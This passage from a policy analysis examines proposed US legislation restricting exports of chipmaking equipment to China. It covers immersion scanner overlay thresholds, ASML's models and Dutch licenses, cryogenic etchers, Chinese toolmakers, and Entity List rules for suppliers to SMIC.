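and real dry scanners, at 0.93, give 51.9 nm. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, which is what makes 1.35 possible. Solving the formula for 45 nm gives an aperture of 1.07, so at 193 nm the cut-off admits immersion machines and nothing else. Scanners that use longer wavelengths do worse still.

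Whether a scanner falls within a 45 nm limit depends on the value of K. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list has used 0.35, which puts the same immersion scanner at 50 nm, outside the limit. With 0.25, practically every immersion scanner in commercial use falls inside it. There is at least one exception: Nikon's first production model, from 2006, had a numerical aperture of 1.07, which gives 45.1 nm.

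### The overlay test

Immersion machines are distinguished from one another by their overlay. The rules use "dedicated chuck overlay", which is the alignment error between two patterns printed by the same machine. It matters most when a factory splits a dense pattern between two exposures. Suppose the factory wants 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps, and prints every second line in the first exposure and the rest in the second. If the second set lands 2.4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.6 nm and 22.4 nm. With an error of 1.5 nm, they alternate between 18.5 nm and 21.5 nm. Uneven gaps make wires short-circuit or perform unpredictably, and the errors add up over dozens of layers.

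In December 2024 BIS drew two lines, at 1.50 nm and 2.40 nm:

- **Overlay of 1.50 nm or less (3B001.f.1).** A license is necessary for any buyer in China. If no end-use or end-user rule applies, as with the maker of car chips, BIS decides case by case.
- **Overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm (3B993.f.1).** There is no countrywide requirement, so only the end-use and end-user rules matter.
- **Overlay above 2.40 nm.** An immersion scanner this imprecise falls into 3B991, a general entry for less sensitive tools. Again there is no countrywide requirement.

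The middle group had been in 3B001 since October 2023. When BIS moved it to 3B993, it kept 3B001 for equipment used only for advanced chips or designed specifically for them. BIS still described the tools in 3B993 as enabling advanced production, so it has never claimed that a scanner with an overlay of 1.6 nm cannot make advanced chips.

Overlay is also easier to change than resolution, because the lens fixes the aperture but owners can improve alignment with better measurements and software. BIS tried to limit such upgrades by adding some accessories to 3B993. One entry covers separate instruments that measure a wafer's shape before exposure and use the result to improve an immersion scanner's overlay or focus. Another covers anything designed to raise a controlled scanner's hourly output by more than 1 percent. Both restrictions depend on the buyer, like the rest of 3B993, so a factory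 that makes only older chips can generally buy the accessories too.

### ASML's models and the Dutch licenses

ASML's range falls neatly on either side of the 1.50 nm line:

| ASML model | Approximate overlay on one machine | US classification | Dutch license requirement since |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1970i | Between 1.50 and 2.40 nm | 3B993.f.1 | September 2024 |
| NXT:1980i | 1.6 nm | 3B993.f.1 | September 2024 |
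| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 3B001.f.1 | September 2023 |
| NXT:2050i and later | 1 nm or better | 3B001.f.1 | September 2023 |

The NXT:1980i and the NXT:2000i differ by only about 0.2 nm, yet a countrywide license requirement applies to one and not the other. In the late 2010s, ASML sold the NXT:1980i to foundries that were developing 10 nm and 7 nm processes.

The two dates in the last column reflect a dispute over which government should license the sales. The Dutch government began to require licenses for the NXT:2000i and its successors on 1 September 2023. The following month, BIS claimed authority over the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i when bound for advanced logic factories, by cutting the permitted share of US content to zero. That rule exempts machines from a country that has put such equipment on its own control list. The Netherlands did so for both models on 7 September 2024, and ASML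 announced that it would apply to the Dutch government for those licenses instead of the US government. BIS's wider rules of December 2024 also largely exempt Dutch shipments.

ASML now needs a Dutch license to sell any model in the table to any Chinese buyer, but many buyers can still get the machines. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026), an article in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, reports that certain Chinese companies face restrictions on the more advanced models, while ASML continues to supply immersion machines to other parts of the market.

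The decision seems to depend on the factory as well as the machine. When BIS added more Chinese sites to its restricted list in December 2024, ASML warned that its immersion exports to those sites could suffer if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment (Silicon Saxony, *ASML*, 2024). The Dutch government can also withdraw a license it has already granted. Shortly before January 2024, it partly revoked one for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China.

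Nikon faces a similar system in Japan, which added immersion lithography to its control list for all destinations in July 2023. It was one of 23 categories of chipmaking equipment that Japan added that month, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

### What each version of the bill would change

All three texts would abolish the distinction between better and worse overlay, but they do it in different words.

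The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, includes "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines" in its guaranteed minimum, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The second phrase was evidently written with the 1.50 nm and 2.40 nm overlay thresholds in mind.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) names the same machines but leaves out the phrase about overlay. The omission doesn't change which machines are covered, because "all" immersion machines already includes the imprecise ones.

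The amended House bill still bans immersion scanners, although it no longer mentions immersion lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools and left the core proposals intact. The U.S. House of Representatives substitute covers scanners by cross-reference. It applies to everything in 3B001, and also to equipment that meets the parameters of 3B993.f.1 "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2". The excluded parameter is the overlay range, so the exclusion removes a limit and widens the ban. The two remaining conditions are a wavelength of at least 193 nm and an MRF of 45 nm or less, and by the arithmetic above, only immersion scanners meet both.

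For the maker of car chips, the results would be:

| Immersion scanner | US rules today | House bill as introduced; Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i or later | License needed, case-by-case review | License needed, policy of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
| NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i | Generally no license | License needed, policy of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
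| Older model, overlay above 2.40 nm | Generally no license | License needed, policy of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |

The second and third rows would change most. The ban on immersion scanners would apply to every buyer in China except existing factories that foreign companies own and operate. News reports sometimes describe it more narrowly. The Next Web, for example, wrote that the bill would prohibit immersion sales to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, the companies that would also face the separate factory prohibition.

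The third row includes second-hand machines. All three texts control transfers within a country of concern, so one Chinese factory could not freely sell its ten-year-old scanner to another once the rules covered that machine. Under BIS's definition, however, a move within China is a transfer only if the end user or end use changes. BIS gives the example of a supplier that exports a tool to a warehouse and later moves it to the factory that was always going to use it, which is not a transfer and needs no new license. A Chinese company that had scanners in storage when the rules took effect could therefore still move them into its own factory, but it would need somebody to install them, and the bill counts installation as servicing.

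Each text covers at least immersion scanners, and the agencies could go further. If Chinese dry scanners also fall short of ASML's, the general test would require the agencies to add dry scanners to the list. Most discussion of the bill assumes that ASML could keep selling them.

### How much ASML sells in China

China's share of ASML's sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, and the company expected about 20 percent in 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026). The 41 percent is China's share of machine sales alone. With servicing and upgrades included, China accounted for €10.2 billion of ASML's €28.3 billion in sales in 2024, or 36 percent, according to the company's annual report. The 2025 figure also appears to be a share of machine sales. ASML sold roughly €24 billion of machines that year, so a third comes to about €8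 billion.

ASML's expectation for 2026 is also uncertain. In December 2024 the company forecast that China would account for about 20 percent of its total 2025 sales, including servicing. The actual share was far higher, even allowing for the difference between the two measures. Chinese demand could exceed ASML's forecast again, because the threat of a ban gives buyers another reason to order early.

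ASML reports its sales by machine type and by region, but not by both together, so its accounts do not show how much of its Chinese revenue comes from immersion scanners. In April 2026, CNBC cited analysts who reasoned that the bill would affect older lithography tools worth 10 to 15 percent of ASML's sales. Because China buys about half of those tools, they estimated a loss of around 5 percent of sales, a figure TrendForce repeated, though half of 10 to 15 percent is 5 to 7.5 percent.

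A ban on every immersion model may reduce ASML's sales by more than 7.5 percent, the top of that range. If China provides 20 percent of ASML's sales, a loss of 5 to 7.5 percent means that immersion scanners make up only 25 to 38 percent of the Chinese business. The share could easily be larger, because ASML cannot sell its EUV machines in China and an immersion scanner costs several times as much as a dry one, though servicing and upgrades also bring in a good part of the revenue.

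### The argument for a countrywide ban

The best argument for removing the overlay distinction is that it does not separate machines that can make advanced chips from machines that cannot. BIS concedes this in its description of 3B993. If an NXT:1980i can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, the present rule depends entirely on knowing who has the machine and how they are using it.

Supporters say that Chinese companies exploit the current rules. TrendForce, drawing on Tom's Hardware, describes the risk that a company like SMIC could buy scanners for a factory that makes older chips and then redirect them to one capable of 7 nm production. A countrywide ban would prevent this by blocking the sale. The argument is plausible, but it is weaker for scanners than for simpler tools, because ASML's engineers would probably notice that a machine had moved. Large-scale diversion would work only if ASML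 missed or ignored it, or if the buyer could manage without ASML's help.

FDD Action's *H.R. 8170 / S. 4281, Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) puts more weight on quantity. The group, which lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, says that Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used them to make advanced logic chips through multipatterning. This argument applies even if nobody breaks the rules. Each 7 nm wafer needs so much scanner time that a large fleet of ordinary immersion machines is a strategic asset, and every further sale gives Chinese chipmakers more room to shift production to advanced chips. Even a scanner that stays in a 28 nm factory may help if it frees another for use elsewhere.

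The bill would mainly change the rules for the NXT:1970i, the NXT:1980i and older models. FDD Action is less accurate when it says that the bill would tighten the rules on "the highest-end DUV machines", which already need a license for any buyer in China.

Restricting immersion scanners also gives leverage over China. The Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts (2026) uses them as its example of chokepoint equipment "that adversaries cannot produce indigenously". Chinese companies already make etching, deposition and cleaning tools in quantity, so foreign restrictions on those tools hurt China less each year. As long as China cannot make a good immersion scanner, it has no other supplier if ASML and Nikon stop selling.

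A ban's effect would depend partly on how many scanners China already has. ASML's Chinese sales surged in the years before the bill, and TrendForce attributes part of the decline expected in 2026 to demand settling after that surge. A ban on new machines would limit how fast SMIC and others could expand, but it would not remove the capacity they have already built. Supporters look to the servicing restrictions to reduce that capacity.

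### The cost to makers of older chips

A countrywide ban would also affect factories that have not been accused of making advanced chips. TrendForce, citing CNBC, reports that SMIC and Hua Hong still rely on ASML's DUV machines for their less advanced products. Immersion scanners print the finest layers of chips from roughly the 45 nm generation down to 22 nm, including many car controllers, wireless chips and display drivers. BIS does not classify any of these chips as advanced-node.

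The sponsors intend this. The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner lists immersion lithography among the tools that the bill would bar "for advanced and legacy chips". They can defend this by arguing that the machines are interchangeable, but the bill gives up BIS's principle of targeting advanced production.

In the short term, the company in the example would keep its existing scanners but be unable to expand. It might also be able to do more with dry scanners. Double patterning would bring a dry scanner's pitch down to 58 nm, which is finer than 28 nm wiring requires. Each double-patterned layer would need additional deposition, etching and cutting, so the chips would cost more. The company would lose this option if the agencies also listed dry scanners under the general test.

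China's commerce ministry warned in April 2026 that the US legislation would "severely disrupt" international trade and undermine the stability of the semiconductor supply chain. The Next Web, which reported the statement, expects the disruption to extend well beyond China. Restricting immersion scanners would immediately hurt ASML, Nikon and their suppliers, as well as customers who buy older chips from Chinese factories. Those customers could buy from foundries elsewhere, but probably at higher prices.

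### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

The other main objection is that a ban would create a protected market for Chinese scanner makers. The Chinese news outlet ICSmart, as summarised by TrendForce, expects the bill to cause difficulties in the near term and to strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency in the longer term.

The Next Web reports that China already requires its chipmakers to buy half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers and aims for 80 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2030, with an entirely domestic 7 nm production line among its priorities. Supporters of the bill can fairly say that Beijing will fund a domestic immersion scanner whatever Congress does.

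Besides government money, a toolmaker needs customers who will run its machines daily, report the faults and buy the improved version. A Chinese chipmaker can meet a 50 percent quota with domestic etchers and cleaning tools, which are good, and still buy its scanners from ASML. Few factory managers would choose an unproven scanner for a profitable 28 nm line while an NXT:1980i is available. A ban would stop them from buying ASML's scanners, and the factories making older chips would become the test customers that Chinese scanner makers have lacked.

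A narrower ban would have less of this effect. If only advanced factories lost access to ASML's machines, Chinese toolmakers would have to prove their scanners at 7 nm, the hardest place to start. A countrywide ban would let them start at 28 nm or above, where overlay requirements are looser. But the bill would also cut them off from foreign components, and a scanner needs a laser and optics that few companies in the world can make. It is hard to judge from outside whether the extra demand would outweigh the loss of parts.

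### How far Chinese immersion scanners have come

There is little public evidence, and much of it comes from interested parties. In September 2024 China's industry ministry published a catalogue of domestic equipment that included a 193 nm scanner with a resolution of 65 nm or better and an overlay of 8 nm or better. By the US formula, a 65 nm resolution needs a numerical aperture of only about 0.74, so this was almost certainly a dry machine. Its listed overlay was more than three times the 2.40 nm upper limit in 3B993.

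A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was meant for 28 nm production, and SMIC hoped to reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Such a test shows that a prototype exists and that a serious customer thinks it worth trying, but making a scanner reliable enough for volume production usually takes years more.

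Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known scanner maker, has made the boldest claim. In April 2026 the Korean newspaper JoongAng reported that SMEE was promoting an immersion scanner capable of making 10 nm chips. The company described it as "already being mass-produced and sold to customers". Van Gerven relays the report and notes that it gave no specifications.

No immersion scanner can print 10 nm features in one exposure, so such a claim must mean that a factory could make 10 nm chips by using SMEE's machine with multipatterning. Whether that is practical depends on the scanner's overlay, how many wafers it handles in an hour and how often it breaks down. Without those figures, the claim supports only the conclusion that SMEE has a product to sell. If SMEE had reached an overlay of around 2 nm, its scanner would be in the same class as the NXT:1970i, and the argument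 that China has nowhere else to buy such machines would be much weaker.

The Senate bill's test for a real substitute requires much more than that, since it sets a 75 percent threshold and relies on the preferences of foreign chipmakers. SMEE has not published a production figure or the name of a foreign customer.

Passing that test would not lift the ban on immersion scanners, though, because each version of the bill puts them in its guaranteed minimum, from which the agencies cannot remove them. If SMEE or Yuliangsheng succeeded in 2029, ASML would still be barred from a market that Chinese companies could by then supply. The ban would last at least until the five-year sunset under either House text, and until Congress changed the law under the Senate bill.

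## Selling cryogenic and other etch tools

The sponsors loosened the proposed restrictions on etch tools more than those on scanners. The House bill as introduced and the Senate bill would keep every cryogenic etcher out of China, along with two other groups of machines. The amended House bill does not mention any of them, but its countrywide ban would still cover some etch tools because it applies to everything in 3B001. Chinese toolmakers come closest to their foreign rivals in etching, so the sponsors' claim that the bill restricts machines China cannot make is harder to defend for etch tools.

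### Why memory makers need deep holes

A 3D NAND factory starts by depositing a tall stack of alternating films, usually silicon oxide and silicon nitride. An etcher then cuts billions of holes straight down through the stack. The factory lines the holes with materials that store charge, and a memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer. One etch makes the holes for the cells on every level, so adding layers is a cheap way to add capacity.

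Each pair of films is about 50 nm thick, and each hole is about 100 nm wide. A hole through 200 pairs is therefore about 10 micrometres deep, with an aspect ratio (depth divided by width) of about 100:1.

The etcher fires ions straight down while a reactive gas etches the material chemically. In a hole this deep, fresh gas cannot easily reach the bottom and waste gas cannot easily get out, so the etch slows down. Stray ions hit the walls, and the hole bulges, twists or tapers. Cells at the bottom then behave differently from cells at the top.

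Near room temperature, the plasma also has to coat the walls with a carbon-rich polymer to stop the gas from etching sideways, and this coating narrows the mouth of the hole. Cooling the wafer to tens of degrees below zero reduces the need for the polymer. Reactive molecules such as hydrogen fluoride stick to the cold surface, and ions strike them at the bottom of the hole and drive the reaction. Far fewer ions strike the walls, so the walls react slowly.

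Engineers at Tokyo Electron reported at the 2023 VLSI Symposium, a chip conference, that their cryogenic process had etched a hole 10 micrometres deep in 33 minutes, or about 300 nm a minute. In 2024 Thorsten Lill of Lam Research and colleagues reported etching the oxide and nitride films at 640 nm a minute with a hydrogen fluoride plasma, against 310 nm with separate sources of hydrogen and fluorine. Lam says that its latest cryogenic process etches two and a half times as fast as conventional methods, and that the width of a hole 10 micrometres deep varies by less than 0.1 percent from top to bottom. All these figures come from companies that sell the machines, or from research they took part in.

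A factory without a cryogenic etcher can still make tall chips by adding steps, as in multipatterning. It can build the stack in two or three parts, called decks, and etch holes through each one before adding the next. Each added deck needs another etch, and its holes have to line up with those below, which raises both the cost of the chips and the share that fail.

### Through-silicon vias and cobalt

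The two other groups of tools have little to do with NAND. A factory typically makes through-silicon vias for high-bandwidth memory by etching holes about 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep into the silicon, lining them with an insulator and filling them with copper. It then grinds the back of the wafer, and another etcher removes the silicon still covering the ends of the copper. Without the vias, signals would have to travel around the edges of the dies, where there is room for far fewer connections.

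The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in December 2024 that almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contain high-bandwidth memory, because a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. China's own AI chips relied on imported memory stacks, and BIS began to require a license for those as well. Chinese memory makers that want to replace the imports need tools for making vias.

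Cobalt deposition tools serve advanced logic chips. Copper needs a barrier layer, which takes up much of the space in the narrowest wires and contacts. Cobalt can work with a thinner barrier, and Intel used it for the finest wiring of its 10 nm chips. Older processes use cobalt too. Around the 180 nm to 90 nm generations, many chipmakers sputtered a thin cobalt film onto silicon to make better electrical contacts, and some factories still run those processes.

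### Today's rules for etch tools

BIS classifies etchers by what they can do and by certain parts inside them. These are the entries as it wrote them in December 2024:

| Entry | What it covers | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.1.a and c.2 | Dry or wet etching that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon | Freeing the stacked silicon sheets in the newest transistors |
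| 3B001.c.1.c | Directional dry etching with pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a chuck with 20 or more separately controlled temperature zones | Many precise etches |
| 3B001.c.3 | Exposing vias from the back of the wafer, with certain controls for evenness | High-bandwidth memory |
| 3B001.c.4 | Etching vias to 10:1 or deeper, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by 2 percent or less | High-bandwidth memory |
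| 3B993.c.1 | Etching insulators beyond 30:1 with openings under 100 nm, using pulsed power and valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds | 3D NAND and other deep features |
| 3B993.c.2 | Etching insulators beyond 30:1 with openings under 40 nm, on 300 mm wafers | DRAM capacitors |
| 3B993.c.3 | Like 3B001.c.1.c, but with valves under 500 milliseconds and 10 or more zones | Less precise versions of the same etches |

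As with scanners, a 3B001.c tool needs a license for any buyer in China, while whether a 3B993 tool needs one depends on the buyer and the intended use.

The 3B993 thresholds are low for modern NAND. A hole 100 nm wide with a 30:1 aspect ratio is 3 micrometres deep, enough for about 60 layers at the spacing above, while advanced-node NAND begins at 128 layers. Many factories outside the advanced-node definition therefore need etchers that meet these thresholds. BIS gave a similar reason for moving high-aspect-ratio etch from 3B001 to 3B993, the tools' "established usage in non-advanced-node fabrication applications".

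### Where a cryogenic etcher falls

None of these entries mentions wafer temperature, so US rules have no separate category for cryogenic etchers. If Lam wanted to sell one to a small Chinese company that makes 96-layer NAND and is not on the Entity List, it would have to check the machine's other features to see whether an entry covers it.

If the machine has pulsed power, fast valves and a chuck with 20 or more temperature zones, it meets 3B001.c.1.c, and Lam needs a license. If the chuck has only 12 zones, the machine probably belongs in 3B993.c.1, and Lam can generally sell it to this buyer without a license. A machine with 20 zones could fit both entries, because 3B993.c.1 does not exclude tools already in 3B001. The stricter entry should then apply, since BIS expects exporters to check its entries in order of strictness.

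Whether a tool needs a license can therefore depend on the number of zones in its chuck, but not on the cooling that makes it useful for NAND. Toolmakers rarely publish the number of zones, so an outsider cannot tell from a brochure which rule applies to a given model. BIS seems to have expected most NAND etchers to fall under 3B993, which covers high-aspect-ratio etching, but its wording does not guarantee that.

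The question matters less for the largest customer, YMTC, China's main maker of 3D NAND. It has been on the Entity List since 2022, so Lam needs a license to sell it any etcher. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* similarly calls the April amendment's concession on cryogenic etch narrower than it looks, because existing rules already restrict these tools for advanced-node factories.

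### What each version would ban

The U.S. House text of 2 April and the Senate bill both name cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools and via tools, but neither defines "cryogenic". Researchers at Hitachi published work on etching silicon at very low temperatures in 1988, and university laboratories now use the technique at around −110 °C to make sensors and optical parts. On a plain reading, both bills could cover these laboratory machines, which have no role in making memory chips.

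The amended text before the U.S. House of Representatives drops the three names and keeps 3B001, but no etch or deposition tools from 3B993. For a Chinese factory that makes only older chips and is not a covered facility, the results would be:

| Tool | US rules today | House bill as introduced; Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon-germanium etcher in 3B001 | License needed | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
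| Cryogenic etcher in 3B001 | License needed | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Cryogenic etcher in 3B993 | Generally no license | Policy of denial | Not in the guaranteed minimum |
| Other etcher in 3B993 | Generally no license | Policy of denial unless the agencies remove it | Not in the guaranteed minimum |
| Via etcher in 3B001 | License needed | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
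| Via etcher for shallower holes | Generally no license | Policy of denial | Not in the guaranteed minimum |
| Tool that lines vias or fills them with copper | Generally no license | Policy of denial | Not in the guaranteed minimum |
| Cobalt plating or vapour deposition tool in 3B001 | License needed | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Simple cobalt sputtering tool | Generally no license | Policy of denial | Not in the guaranteed minimum |

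The amendment would exempt only some etch tools from the countrywide ban. The ban would still cover etchers for the newest transistors and for high-bandwidth memory, as well as any cryogenic machine with enough temperature zones. Tom's Hardware is therefore wrong to say that scanners are now the only machines under a countrywide prohibition.

The amended House bill's concession on vias is larger than it first appears, because BIS controls tools for etching deep vias but has no entry for the tools that fill them with copper. The two earlier bills would add controls on the filling tools. Under the amended bill, a Chinese company could buy the copper-plating machine but not the best etcher to go with it. Chipmakers also use copper plating for ordinary wiring, so a ban on via deposition tools would be hard to confine to high-bandwidth memory.

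"Not in the guaranteed minimum" does not mean exempt, because a cryogenic etcher could return to the list under the general test.

The components the amended bill singles out for assessment include several etcher parts, such as electrostatic chucks. If the agencies listed the chucks, Lam might need a license to sell a spare chuck but not a complete etcher. This is because BIS normally classifies an assembled machine as a whole, while a replacement part shipped alone has its own classification. Chucks wear out, so this could become a serious problem for a factory a few years after it buys the machine.

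### Who wanted the change

Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the removal of many restrictions to objections from allies and American technology companies. One expert described the first version as a "runaway train". Manufacturers complained that restrictions reduce their exports and sales.

Reuters does not say who asked for the cryogenic provision in particular to be removed. The two makers of the tools it names, Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan, had the most obvious interest in removing it. If both companies wanted this, it would fit the report that pressure came from both industry and allies. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the sponsors may also have had a technical reason, since the original wording was so broad.

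Narrowing the bill probably saves Lam and Tokyo Electron few NAND sales. Reuters reports that the narrower bill still stops foreign firms from selling to YMTC's restricted factories. Every version exempts the large foreign-owned NAND plants already in China from the countrywide ban. The change therefore affects only sales to new entrants, new foreign-owned plants and buyers with other uses for the machines. The two companies may have been more worried about which tools Congress would name next.

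The Senate sponsors have not publicly dropped the provision. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026), their April summary, lists cryogenic etch in the minimum ban. TrendForce (2026) cautioned in July that the final control list could still change. The three names could return if Congress passes a text based on the Senate bill.

### How much the toolmakers earn in China

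Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had combined revenue of $19 billion from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies' annual reports show how much of their business that represents. Tokyo Electron's report gives a similar picture for Japan's largest toolmaker:

| Company | Financial year ending | Revenue from China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | October 2025 | About $8.5 billion | 30% |
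| Lam Research | June 2025 | About $6.2 billion | 34% |
| Tokyo Electron | March 2025 | About ¥1 trillion ($6.6 billion) | Just over 40% |

These sums explain why the companies lobby, but the etch provisions put far less revenue at risk. The sums also include deposition tools, spare parts and servicing, and they cover sales to foreign-owned factories in China. None of the three companies separately reports its Chinese revenue from cryogenic etchers. A cobalt ban would hurt Applied more than a cryogenic one, because Applied is a leading supplier of cobalt deposition equipment. Lam has more to lose from restrictions on via equipment, because it sells both the etchers and the copper-plating machines.

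Tom's Hardware also notes that direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34 percent, even as the three American companies earned so much there. Lam builds many of its machines in Malaysia and Applied builds many in Singapore, which partly explains the difference. The bill defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that produces covered equipment and is not a country of concern. Malaysia and Singapore could therefore face the same deadline as the Netherlands and Japan, a possibility that people debating the bill have largely overlooked.

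Cryogenic etching is a clear example of the sponsors' complaint about uneven controls, since a Chinese customer that cannot buy from Lam has only one other established supplier. Dropping the provision leaves the controls uneven wherever the factory ban does not apply.

### What AMEC and NAURA can make

China's two leading etch companies are AMEC, a Shanghai firm whose founder had worked at Lam and Applied, and NAURA, a larger Beijing company with a broader range of tools. AMEC sold about 7.3 billion yuan ($1 billion) of etch equipment in 2024, and NAURA reported more than 8 billion yuan. Both make etchers for through-silicon vias.

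AMEC's 2024 annual report describes a 60:1 machine for etching deep holes in insulators as standard equipment in Chinese factories, and a 90:1 model as close to reaching the market. At 60:1, a hole 100 nm wide is 6 micrometres deep, enough for about 120 layers at the spacing used earlier. Two decks would give a chip with about 240 layers without a cryogenic tool.

YMTC has already gone further than that. The teardown firm TechInsights found a YMTC memory chip on sale in early 2025 with about 270 working layers in two decks. At the same spacing, each deck would need holes with an aspect ratio of nearly 70:1, somewhat deeper than AMEC's standard machine can etch. YMTC may have used Lam etchers it bought before the US put it on the Entity List in 2022, thinner films, or an early version of AMEC's next model. In any case, YMTC kept adding layers after losing American suppliers.

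Cryogenic etching itself is harder to judge because neither AMEC nor NAURA has published production figures comparable to the public results of Lam and Tokyo Electron. A conventional machine that reaches 90:1 would narrow the gap in depth, but it could still be slower or produce less uniform holes.

### Does etching pass the bill's own test?

In 2015, after a petition from the industry association SEMI, the Commerce Department found that China had its own source of plasma etchers comparable to American ones, in large enough quantities to make the US export control ineffective. It dropped the control soon afterwards. The finding concerned the etchers of that time, well before 100:1 holes, but it shows that China has had a credible etch industry since at least 2015.

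The rules for selling etch tools currently depend on the version of the bill. Two companies with combined etch sales of more than $2 billion a year would seem to meet the "high volume" test in both House texts, at least for ordinary etchers.

The Senate bill's 75 percent threshold is much harder to reach. SEMI put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at about $50 billion in 2024. If etching made up a fifth of that, which is typical, China's etch market was worth about $10 billion, and AMEC and NAURA supplied little more than 20 percent of it. They have grown since, and because their prices are lower, their share of machines sold is larger than their share of revenue. But they would still need to have grown enormously to reach 75 percent, so almost any etcher could still count as a chokepoint under the Senate test.

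The Senate bill relies on the preferences of leading foreign chipmakers to judge quality, and TSMC's choices provide some evidence of these. TSMC, the world's most advanced foundry, used AMEC etchers on its production lines for several years, which suggests that they were good enough for at least some steps. In August 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was removing Chinese equipment, including AMEC's, from its 2 nm lines because it feared US restrictions. The removal is not evidence about the machines' performance, but officials could easily cite it as proof that foreign chipmakers prefer other suppliers.

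The outcome would also depend on how finely the agencies divided the market. If they treated all etchers as one product, strong Chinese machines for older chips could obscure the weakness of Chinese etchers for NAND. The Senate bill suggests narrower groups, because it compares tools "used to accomplish the same function". For etching memory holes, the agencies would then compare AMEC's conventional etcher with the best machine from Lam or Tokyo Electron, whether cryogenic or not. A NAND maker free to choose would almost certainly still prefer the foreign machine. For shallow vias or the simpler etches in power chips, the choice might depend on price, and buyers could choose AMEC or NAURA.

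By the sponsors' reasoning, the case for listing the cryogenic etcher is stronger than for most of the etch tools in 3B993. The amended House bill no longer names it and leaves the decision to officials, who might find that the evidence requires them to put it back. But they would have to be willing to make that finding, and Reuters notes that the Trump administration has held back from updating the equipment controls.

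## Supplying a Chinese chipmaker or toolmaker

The bill's countrywide ban applies to particular machines, while its factory ban depends mostly on who owns the plant and covers even goods that are not considered sensitive. In one hypothetical case, an American company wants to sell SMIC a batch furnace, which grows thin oxide films on wafers, for a factory in Tianjin that makes older chips. In another, an American company wants to sell a radio-frequency generator to NAURA, a Beijing toolmaker that will build it into an etcher.

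Several companies have sold furnaces of this kind for decades, and NAURA makes them too, so the furnace would probably not count as covered equipment. It falls under 3B991, which has no countrywide license requirement. Under current rules, the outcome depends on which SMIC company is buying.

### The five chipmakers and the Entity List

BIS lists companies by name and address, and the license requirement generally covers anything subject to the EAR, down to a box of screws, whether the company is buying the goods, passing them on or using them. Each entry has its own review standard. On 1 January 2026, a date that matters in the amended House bill, the position of the five chipmakers was as follows:

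- SMIC had been on the list since December 2020, along with many of its subsidiaries. BIS set a presumption of denial for items that only production at 10 nm or below requires, and case-by-case review for the rest.
- Huawei had been on it since May 2019, and BIS had added about 150 affiliates by August 2020. A foreign direct product rule written for Huawei also restricts what foreign foundries can make for it.
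- YMTC had been on it since December 2022. BIS cited the risk that YMTC would pass goods to Huawei and to the camera maker Hikvision.
- CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, was not on the list.
- Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was not on it either.

A supplier to CXMT or Hua Hong therefore needs a license only if the machine itself is restricted or the factory makes advanced-node chips.

Suppliers can sometimes keep selling to a company on the list. BIS granted SMIC's suppliers 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion in less than six months, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. It approved more than nine in ten applications. The dollar figure is the most that suppliers could have shipped, and actual sales were probably much lower.

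The footnote 5 marking matters when the furnace is made outside the United States. A South Korean company's furnace with 20 percent US content normally falls outside US rules, even if the buyer is on the Entity List, because the de minimis threshold for China is 25 percent. But if the buyer's entry carries footnote 5, the furnace comes under the EAR if it contains even one chip made with American technology or equipment. The exemption for allied countries does not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

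The 16 entities that carried the marking in December 2024 included several SMIC companies and some chip factories with reported ties to Huawei. BIS can add the marking whenever it amends an entry, so a supplier has to check the buyer's current entry.

### One furnace, two SMIC factories

In 2020, BIS listed several SMIC companies, including the older one in Tianjin that runs a 200 mm factory, so a furnace for that factory needs a license. Under the standard BIS set at the time, officials would decide on the license case by case, because the furnace is not specifically required for making 10 nm chips.

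In August 2022 SMIC announced a 300 mm factory in the same city for chips at 28 nm and above, and set up a new company to run it. The 2020 entries don't include that company because it didn't exist yet. Unless BIS has added the company since, a supplier that knows the factory makes no advanced-node chips can ship a furnace there without a license.

The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. BIS's section 744.23, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers factories whose technology the supplier cannot establish, but for those it requires a license only for electronics-related equipment, materials, software and technology. The furnace is in that group, but an ordinary vacuum pump is in another category and could ship without a license.

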